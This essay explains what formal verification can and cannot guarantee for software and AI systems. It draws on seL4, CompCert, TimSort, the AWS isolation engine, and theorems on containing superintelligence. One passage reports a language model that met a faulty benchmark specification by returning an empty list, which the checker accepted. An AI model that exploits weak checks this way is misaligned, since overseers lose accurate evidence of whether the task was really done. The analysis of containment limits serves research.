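# The limits of formal methods in AI safety

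## What does a formal guarantee say, and what would keeping pace mean?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a computer system, stating what it must do, and determining whether it does. The central technique is formal verification, which means proving by mathematical deduction that a system meets a stated property in every case that the model of the system covers. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the systems that researchers have verified. Most industrial software has never been formally verified, because the proofs are hard and slow to write. Some researchers now hope to extend the same kind of guarantee to AI systems. A program of a few lines is the easiest place to see what a guarantee contains and what it leaves out.

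### A sorting function

Before anyone can prove that a function f correctly sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, someone has to define "correct" in a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A first attempt might be that sorted(f(x)) holds for every input list x, where a list is sorted if no element is larger than the one after it.

A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this specification. The empty list counts as sorted because it has no adjacent elements out of order, so the proof takes one line. The proof is valid, but the programmer also wanted the output to contain the numbers from the input, and the specification doesn't require that.

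The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, each appearing as often as before. This clause would be too weak alone, since a function that returns its input untouched satisfies it. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on verified programming, joins the two into its definition of a correct sorting algorithm:

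for every list x, Permutation(x, f(x)) and sorted(f(x)).

The empty-list function now fails on every non-empty input. A list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement, so the specification fully determines the output. It sets no limit on running time, so a function that took a century to sort ten numbers would still pass.

The textbook's program is insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first element of a list and then inserts the first element where it belongs. The proof uses one lemma showing that inserting a number into a sorted list gives a sorted list, and another showing that inserting adds exactly that number and loses none. The theorem then follows for lists of every length by induction. The empty list sorts to itself, and if the function correctly sorts every list of length n, it correctly sorts every list of length n + 1, because it sorts the last n elements and then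 inserts the first.

A formal guarantee applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it. In a textbook model, numbers can be arbitrarily large and memory never runs out. Real machines store integers in a fixed number of bits, so sums that are too large overflow. Some verification tools require users to account for overflow. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs together with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded less often in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, than in Dafny, where integers are unbounded. The researchers list overflow among the probable reasons.

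People write such proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which also checks them mechanically. The part that does the checking can be small. Lean turns the user's commands into a complete proof object, which a component called the kernel checks. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that bugs in the rest of Lean therefore do not undermine the result. Independent checkers can also recheck the proof object. It makes no difference who found the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid one even if a language model wrote it.

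Every formal guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to: the specification, the model of the machine, the assumptions and the checker. If someone compiles the verified program and runs it, the trusted base also includes the compiler and the runtime system. No checker can establish that the specification is right. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

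Language models do find the empty-list answer in practice. One task in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. Its specification had a faulty membership clause: a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the output. The empty list satisfies this clause for any input, because both conditions are false for every number. A model returned the empty list and the checker accepted it. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

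Models can write specifications that are too weak or too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well models turn informal requirements into formal ones. In one task, the program had to find the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that checked for a possible rectangle but didn't require the smallest ratio. On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so strict that it rejected correct answers.

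Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people need. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and officials, describes them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Only verification can end in a proof, because the requirement starts as an idea in somebody's head and no theorem connects that idea to the formula. To still gain some confidence in the specification, *Software Foundations* suggests stating it in two ways and proving them equivalent, for example "every element is at most its neighbour" and "every element is at most every later element". If the two are not equivalent, at least one of them is wrong.

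### Proof and testing

People usually gain confidence in a program by running it on some inputs and checking the results. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) calculates how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs, about 18 million billion, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, and that the only hope was to reason from the device's structure instead of treating it as a black box. The proof of insertion sort does this. It covers infinitely many lists with two lemmas because the program has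 a distinct part, the insertion step, that the lemmas can describe.

The sorting program TimSort shows what sampling can miss. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002, and it became the standard sorting method in Java and Android too. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of devices running it well into the billions. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths in a small array, and merges the stretches. The programmers kept the array short because they assumed that each recorded length exceeds the sum of the next two.

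De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) found that the assumption was false when they tried to prove the Java version correct in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*. The merging step checks only the last few lengths. Given 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, it merges 25 and 20, then stops at 120, 80, 45, 30 because the last three lengths are in good order. But 120 is less than 80 + 45. An input of about 67 million elements, built to accumulate such violations, overruns the array and crashes the program. Java's maintainers had enlarged the array after an earlier bug report. The larger array hid the symptom for some sizes but did not fix the cause.

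Much verification work relies on verifiers, tools that search for proofs automatically. Given a system and a property, a verifier tries to certify that the system has the property. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. For safety, soundness is essential, while completeness can be given up. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify a system, the system may lack the property, or it may have the property and the verifier may be too weak to prove it.

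### Programs that nobody wrote

A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic steps. A typical unit takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a text. The numbers w and b are the network's parameters, and large language models have many billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the units, but training sets the parameters, so the network's behaviour is learned rather than written by a programmer. Training starts from random parameters, compares the network's outputs with examples, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

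This removes two things that the sorting proof depended on. Insertion sort has a part whose job can be stated, and the proof has lemmas about that part. Nobody assigned a job to a parameter with the value 0.0173, so the structure Dijkstra wanted to reason from is fully visible but gives a proof very little to use. The specification is often missing too. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph, so a finite set of labelled photographs replaces the definition, and it leaves open what the network should do with every other photograph.

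### What a guarantee is about, and how strong it is

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera and neural network detect a person in the road. "The car is verified" could mean several different things.

A formal guarantee could refer to the ordinary software around the network. Engineers might prove that this software sends the brake command within 50 milliseconds whenever the network reports a person. The proof holds whatever the network does, so it doesn't show whether the network will notice the person. For general-purpose AI, *The Singapore Consensus* mentions proofs about the code that AI systems write, the scaffolding around a model and the measures that contain it.

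The claim could instead concern the trained network as a function. Neural-network verification means proving that a trained network's outputs stay within set limits for all inputs in a given region. For example, the region might be one photograph of a pedestrian together with every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount, and the property might be that the output remains "person". The proof covers this astronomical number of images, but it doesn't cover photographs of other people.

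Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hits people, which is an effect of the system's actions on the world. Proving that it won't requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including tyres, wet roads and people who step off the kerb without looking. The proposals known as guaranteed safe AI aim at guarantees of this kind. Such a theorem describes the road in the model, and it applies to the real road only as far as the model is accurate.

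Claims about any of these also differ in strength. A proof excludes every failure of the stated kind, given its assumptions. A probability bound allows failures but limits how often they happen, and the nuclear and jet-engine industries use this form of assurance. A tester could check the sorting function on randomly drawn lists. If the function fails on a fraction p of such lists, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 passes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The arithmetic is itself a theorem, but the conclusion applies only to lists that arise in the same way as the test lists. It doesn't cover inputs built on purpose, like the one the TimSort researchers constructed.

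An estimate is weaker still, because it is a best guess at a quantity with no guarantee about how far off it may be. For example, a programmer might judge from experience with similar code that the function fails about once in a million lists. Estimates can be careful and useful, and new evidence can raise or lower them. Problems arise when an argument mixes claims of different strengths. A safety argument for the car might combine a proof about the braking software with an estimate of how often the network misses a person, and its conclusion about pedestrians is then no stronger than the estimate.

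### Three measures of pace

Whether formal methods are keeping pace with AI depends on what one measures. The simplest measure is the size of what people can verify, in lines of code for software and in parameters for networks. Size is easy to count, but it is misleading unless one also considers how strong the verified property is. For example, after repairing the sorting program TimSort, de Gouw and colleagues used more than 500 lines of specification to prove that it always finishes and never crashes. They did not prove that its output is in order or that it is a permutation of the input. A function that always returns the empty list would also satisfy what they proved. The theorem was useful because crashing was the actual fault, but it is much weaker than a proof that the program sorts.

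The remaining measure is how much time and labour a proof takes compared with the interval between model releases. The TimSort proof needed over two million inference steps, and although nearly all were automatic, thousands had to be done by hand. By Kleppmann's figures, verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. AI developers release new models within months. How much this matters depends on what the guarantee covers. A proof about the software around a model still holds when the model changes, as long as that software stays the same. But a proof about a trained network holds for one set of parameters, which further training changes, so a proof finished after the next release may describe a system that people no longer use.

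Keeping pace requires progress on system size, the strength of the property proved, and labour together. Researchers can prove something about an enormous system if the property is weak enough. A strong property of a tiny network may take seconds to prove and be of no use to anyone deploying a large one. Proving the same weak properties faster would be progress only on labour.

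## Where have formal guarantees worked, and what did they cost?

The strongest formal guarantees in daily use cover ordinary software: operating-system kernels, compilers, train controls, flight software, and programs that keep cloud customers' data separate. The proof of the seL4 kernel is among the best documented, including the labour it took, so it is a good example of how people prove a strong property of a real system.

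### seL4, layer by layer

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could, including the device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. This left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code behaves as its specification requires.

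The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most general, the abstract specification, states what each call to the kernel does but not how. In scheduling, for example, the kernel chooses which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing, and contains no rule about priorities.

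The executable specification adds the method for choosing a thread. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority level, searches the queues from the highest priority down, and runs the first ready thread it finds. The researchers wrote this version in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The queues duplicate information from elsewhere in the kernel, so the researchers also had to prove that the two copies always match.

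In the C code, the queues are linked lists, and changing a thread's priority means rewriting pointers. Before the researchers could prove anything about this layer, they had to define the meaning of C in Isabelle, down to how the bytes of a number are arranged in memory.

A refinement proof links each layer to the one above it. One system refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. Let R(σ, s) mean that the abstract state σ and the concrete state s describe the same situation. The researchers showed, for every possible step, that

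if R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

By induction, two systems that start in matching states still match after any number of steps. In the scheduling example, the executable specification runs the ready thread with the highest priority. The abstract specification permits any ready thread, including that one. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

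Readers can therefore study the kernel's behavior through the abstract specification, which is a third as long as the C code when both are expressed in Isabelle. Some security properties do not carry over from one layer to the next and need separate proofs. The theorem also rules out crashes, endless loops and buffer overflows inside the kernel. The model allows user programs to do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

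The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and so were the 1,200 lines of boot code that put the kernel into the starting state on which the induction depends. The team relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that manage the processor's caches. Later work removed one of the largest assumptions, that the compiler is correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code.

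### Where the twenty person-years went

The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for every line of C. It took 20 person-years, of which nine went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years of proof. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. That is a lot of work for a small program, but conventional assurance is expensive too. At the industry's rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, certifying seL4 to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would have cost $87 million without proving that the code is correct.

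Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel call. The team proved more than 150. One of the simpler ones is that every reference the kernel might follow points to an object of the expected type. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every kernel operation must be shown to preserve each one. If one function maintains a list, the proof has to show that no other function damages it.

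Student projects and a port to another type of processor had found 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes that somebody had forgotten to carry through, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the chip that manages interrupts returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero.

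After that the team had to keep the proof up to date, and the number of changed lines was a poor guide to how much work that took. When they added a call that bundled a few existing calls together, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants all over the kernel. Re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

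The designers had made many choices with the proof in mind. The kernel ran on a single processor and kept interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, so the proof rarely had to cover cases where something else runs halfway through an operation. The programmers gave up some features of C, such as goto statements and calls through function pointers. The kernel lost little speed as a result. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, although in 2009 the proof did not yet cover seL4's fast version of that operation.

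### Random programs against a verified compiler

A proof about C code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert, a C compiler developed mainly by Xavier Leroy, has its own correctness proof, written in the proof assistant now called Rocq. Its main theorem is also a kind of refinement. If CompCert compiles a program successfully and the program has a definite meaning in C, the machine code does only what the source allows. The first complete version took about three person-years. The theorem depends on formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, and early versions of the proof did not cover part of the front end, which reads the source text and prepares it for translation.

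Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers. They wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs that print a checksum of their variables when they finish. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually identifies which. The method works only for programs with a single correct meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, and 52 cases where the compiler may choose, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

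In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end. In one, the compiled program treated −1 as larger than 1. Two further bugs led CompCert to emit numbers too large for the 16 bits that a PowerPC instruction reserves for them. CompCert's proof was valid, but it relied on a formal model of the processor that omitted this limit.

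Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six CPU-years of testing. Csmith had found some in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours. Yang and colleagues also found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but found none of that kind in CompCert. Testing cannot show that no such bugs exist, and Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Still, the contrast with the unverified optimisers is good evidence that the proof worked.

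### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers and follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, so that the copies stay consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. Each prototype had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and file operations, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols.

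"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. None was in a protocol. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. Verdi's shim was written on the assumption that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. A more alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool missed the error message and reported that verification had succeeded, whatever the code did.

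For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The location of the bugs is more informative. The 16 bugs were in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Engineers can test that much code intensively, and a toolkit the researchers built to do this detected 13 of the 16.

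### Trains, aircraft and hired attackers

Transport companies adopted formal methods before most of the software industry did. Paris opened the driverless Métro line 14 in 1998. Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical control software with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. As with seL4, engineers refine an abstract model in steps and prove each step, but in the B method a tool translates the final model into code. By Abrial's count, line 14 needed about 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proofs. Software found about 92% of the proofs, and the rest took engineers roughly seven months of labour. The proofs apply to the control software, on the assumption that the sensors report the trains' positions correctly and the brakes work.

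Airbus used a weaker kind of guarantee on a larger program. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues built in Paris, looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading past the end of an array. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take, without running the program. If i lies between 0 and 10, then i + 5 lies between 5 and 15, so it is safe to use as a position in an array of 20 elements. Astrée is sound, meaning that it never misses such an error, but its ranges may be wider than necessary, so it can raise false alarms. In 2003 it proved, without human help, that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors. The analysis took less than two hours on a desktop computer, but Astrée's developers had first spent years adapting it to this family of programs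 to eliminate the false alarms. The result doesn't show that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot.

In 2012 the American defence research agency DARPA began its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which tested formal methods by hiring attackers, known as a red team, to break into vehicles. The red team first took over a small commercial drone remotely. After engineers rebuilt the drone's software, partly with verified components, the red team could not take it over again. The programme then moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers ran the seL4 kernel on its mission computer and confined less trusted programs, such as the one for the camera, to separate compartments, without trying to verify all of the helicopter's software. The red team started with full control of the camera's compartment and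 still could not break out of it or disturb the flight. The failed attack shows only that one team could not succeed in the time it had, but the proof about the kernel gives a reason to expect other teams to fail too, at least if they attack through the kernel's own code.

### A proof underneath a commercial cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now applies the same idea to rented computers. A cloud provider divides each physical server into virtual machines for different customers, and a program called a hypervisor has to stop these machines from reading or changing each other's data. In June 2026, AWS released servers with a formally verified component that keeps the machines separate, the Nitro Isolation Engine (InfoQ, 2026). In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS engineer Saidi calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. But Columbia Engineering (2021) had already described its own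 SeKVM as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, so the safer claim is that AWS was the first to put one into commercial service.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how AWS engineers moved the isolation task into a small new component and verified that instead of the existing hypervisor. The hypervisor also handles device drivers and business logic, and nobody had designed it for proof. It still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's data, and the engine checks each request before performing it. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that excludes the features that are hardest to reason about.

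They proved that the code they covered meets its specification, never crashes and always finishes each operation. They also proved confidentiality, in a form known as noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. Then the requirement for each step is

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t).

Suppose a machine has one register that the observer can see and one that is private. A program that sets the visible register to 1 whenever the private one is nonzero violates the requirement, because the observer learns something about the private value. Two machines that differ only in their private registers look the same before the program runs but can look different afterward. AWS's version exempts information that the system deliberately releases.

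The proof grew from 260,000 lines of Isabelle in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) to 330,000 by the 2026 release. The seL4 proof of 2009 assumed a single processor, but the chips in these servers have 192 cores, and the AWS team separately verified the locks that coordinate them, using other tools. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes one of those tools.

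The proof still does not cover the whole engine. According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, it covers the main operations for managing virtual machines and their power states, and part of the error handling, but not yet the code for peripheral devices or for delivering interrupts to virtual machines. Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions and says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

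### Conditions for success

In all these cases, the stronger the property, the shorter or more regular the code had to be. The seL4 and AWS teams proved nearly everything one could ask of a program, but both first reduced the program to a small core. The control software for line 14 and the A340 is ten to fifteen times as long as seL4, but it does one job in a repetitive way, and the A340 proof covered only the absence of run-time errors. The program that does a neural network's arithmetic can be a few hundred lines long, and a proof about it is well within reach. But most of what people want to know about the network depends on its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

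The successful projects also had specifications that changed slowly and that experts broadly agreed on. The C standard existed long before CompCert, and in 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a kernel that does nothing except keep programs apart. Even specialists can disagree, though. One of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues counted was that IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their guarantee, linearizability, did not rule this out as they understood the term, and they added a comment to the code instead of changing the specification. Experts have no comparable standard for a network that recognises pedestrians or answers questions, only narrower requirements, such as that a label should stay the same when the pixels change slightly.

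Designing for proof helped most when the property was strong. Researchers proved that a repaired version of TimSort never crashes, even though its programmers had not planned for a proof. But TimSort is a single routine, and the property was modest. The seL4 team structured their kernel to limit the number and difficulty of the invariants. Ordinary neural network training doesn't favour parameters that make a proof easier, but engineers can change the training objective so that it does.

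Someone also has to pay for the proof and its upkeep. Railways, aircraft makers and cloud providers have strong reasons to pay, because a single failure can kill people or drive customers away. AI developers could afford such work, and AI agents now do some of it, as in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which covers the small teaching kernel xv6. Upkeep is harder for a trained network. The seL4 team spent a person-year on re-verification after changing less than 5% of the code, and further training can change every parameter of a network at once.

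The software around a network can meet all of these conditions. If an AWS customer runs a language model in a virtual machine, the proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine applies to it as it does to any other program. For the operations it covers, the proof guarantees limits on the model's access to other customers' machines, but it guarantees nothing about what the model writes to its users.

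## Do theorems rule out verifying capable AI?

The teams behind seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine could simplify their designs until a proof became possible. Some researchers argue that theorems of logic and complexity theory rule out doing the same for capable AI. Most of these theorems are correct, but they rely on narrow mathematical definitions of words such as "contained", "safe" and "trusted", and some headlines go further than the proofs.

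### No algorithm sorts every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Suppose an algorithm H could. Then someone could write a program G that runs H on G's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

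Rice's theorem (1953) extends this by showing that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. The proof takes a program q that has the property and assumes that a program that never stops lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) For any program M and input w, one can build a program M′ that first runs M on w and, if that run ends, behaves exactly like q. M′ has the property exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that decided the property would also solve the halting problem. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's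 Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a version that the proof assistant Rocq has checked.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to harm. It defines a function Harm(R, D), which must decide whether running program R on data D will harm humans, and a controller that blocks R exactly when it would. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then calls a routine named HarmHumans. This program harms people if and only if T stops on I, so a way to compute Harm would also solve the halting problem.

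That result concerns all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. The question is then undecidable even for this single program, because its input could describe any program T and its input I.

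This assumption depends mainly on the system being able to perform the harmful operation. The seL4 kernel also runs arbitrary programs, including malicious ones, and its proof still holds because those programs cannot reach the operations that the kernel withholds. A system can therefore run any computation and still be limited in the actions it can take. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that such an AI could still surpass humans at the tasks they face. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions on the grounds that problems like epidemics and poverty call for unrestricted programs. They give no proof of that, but the worry is reasonable. When an AI system gives advice or writes software, engineers cannot withhold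 harm as a separate operation, because the same answer may help one user and hurt another.

The definition of containment is also strict, because the controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that sometimes blocked a harmless run would fail this definition, although most people would still say that it contained the system. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the error rate will always be above zero in practice. But all of those errors could be unnecessary refusals. Rice's theorem does not rule out a sound but incomplete verifier, which makes only errors of this kind.

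### Safe programs that a sound verifier must miss

Another group of arguments concerns what a sound verifier has to refuse, and one of these uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. If the string instead records a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string prints it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one n-bit string has no program shorter than itself.

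Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound formal theory can prove statements of the form K(x) > n only up to some limit on n. Without such a limit, a program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and then print x. This program needs only the rules of the theory and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n bits, which is less than n once n is large. A program shorter than n bits would then print x, so the theory would have proved K(x) > n even though it is false.

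Hasan (2026) applies this to AI in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x containing the input, the system's output and a policy, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Hasan concludes that no fixed sound verifier can certify all compliant cases above a complexity threshold.

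The conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable part of the statement is K(x) > n, and showing compliance does not require proving it. Suppose the policy limits a car's commanded speed to 50 km/h, and x contains a noisy camera image and the command "30". The noise can make K(x) arbitrarily large, but checking that 30 is at most 50 takes a single step. Whenever a finite calculation settles compliance, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true case of P(x), however complex x is. Hasan's theorem also concerns single pairs of input and output, so little would follow about whole systems even if the conclusion held.

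One theorem of roughly the intended kind is valid. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any sound verifier of n bits fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. This program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound verifier cannot accept any such certificate, because q would then find it and be unsafe. The program therefore searches forever, and is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple verifiers. Each q was about 940 characters longer than its verifier, and none performed the forbidden operation within 100,000 steps. An engineer could add q to the approved programs by hand, but the enlarged verifier would then fail to certify a new q of its own. The loss is small if the missed programs all resemble q, since a program that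 only searches for its own certificate has no practical use.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar program to reach a more dramatic conclusion, that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always answers. Someone writes a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop. If A says yes, the program loops forever; otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system cannot say yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A can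 never give the correct answer, so it is not generally intelligent.

The proof is valid, but the definitions are much narrower than their names suggest. A system counts as safe if it answers "don't know" to everything, or if it empties a bank account without saying anything false. A system that fails a single self-referential puzzle doesn't count as generally intelligent, even if it outperforms people at everything else. The humans in the argument can also use an extra premise, that A is safe, without having proved it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that giving A the same premise produces a new system with a new puzzle. People have such blind spots too, since nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?"

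Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a weaker definition of safety, in which the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, it still gives no answer on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99. They acknowledge that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough for real deployments.

### Finite machines and worst cases

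Real computers have finite memory, so these questions are decidable for them in principle. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and a deterministic run that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But on any modern machine, 2ᵐ is far too many states to check. Pérez-Acle shows that exact checking remains hard even when the question is only whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps. An adversary can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about T steps, roughly as long as running the program, and a faster checker must sometimes abstain or make mistakes.

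Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much broader claim that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. The central argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but that safe learning needs examples only a complete list could supply. The same reasoning would imply that a network cannot learn to recognise cats unless someone first defines a cat completely. Yet people label photographs of cats without such a definition, and networks trained on the labels recognise new cats, though with some errors.

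Yao adds several mathematical proofs, and the one about computing time is the strongest. The proof uses a policy that takes inputs of m bits and behaves safely on input x exactly when a logical formula φ(x) is true. The policy is always safe if and only if φ is a tautology, meaning it is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Deciding this is coNP-complete. One counterexample quickly shows that a formula is not a tautology, but no known method quickly confirms every tautology. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a related hardness result for simplified forms of self-verification, and neural-network verification is hard in a similar sense. All these results concern the worst case. Checking digital circuits is just as hard in the worst case, but chip makers do it routinely because real designs have structure their tools can exploit.

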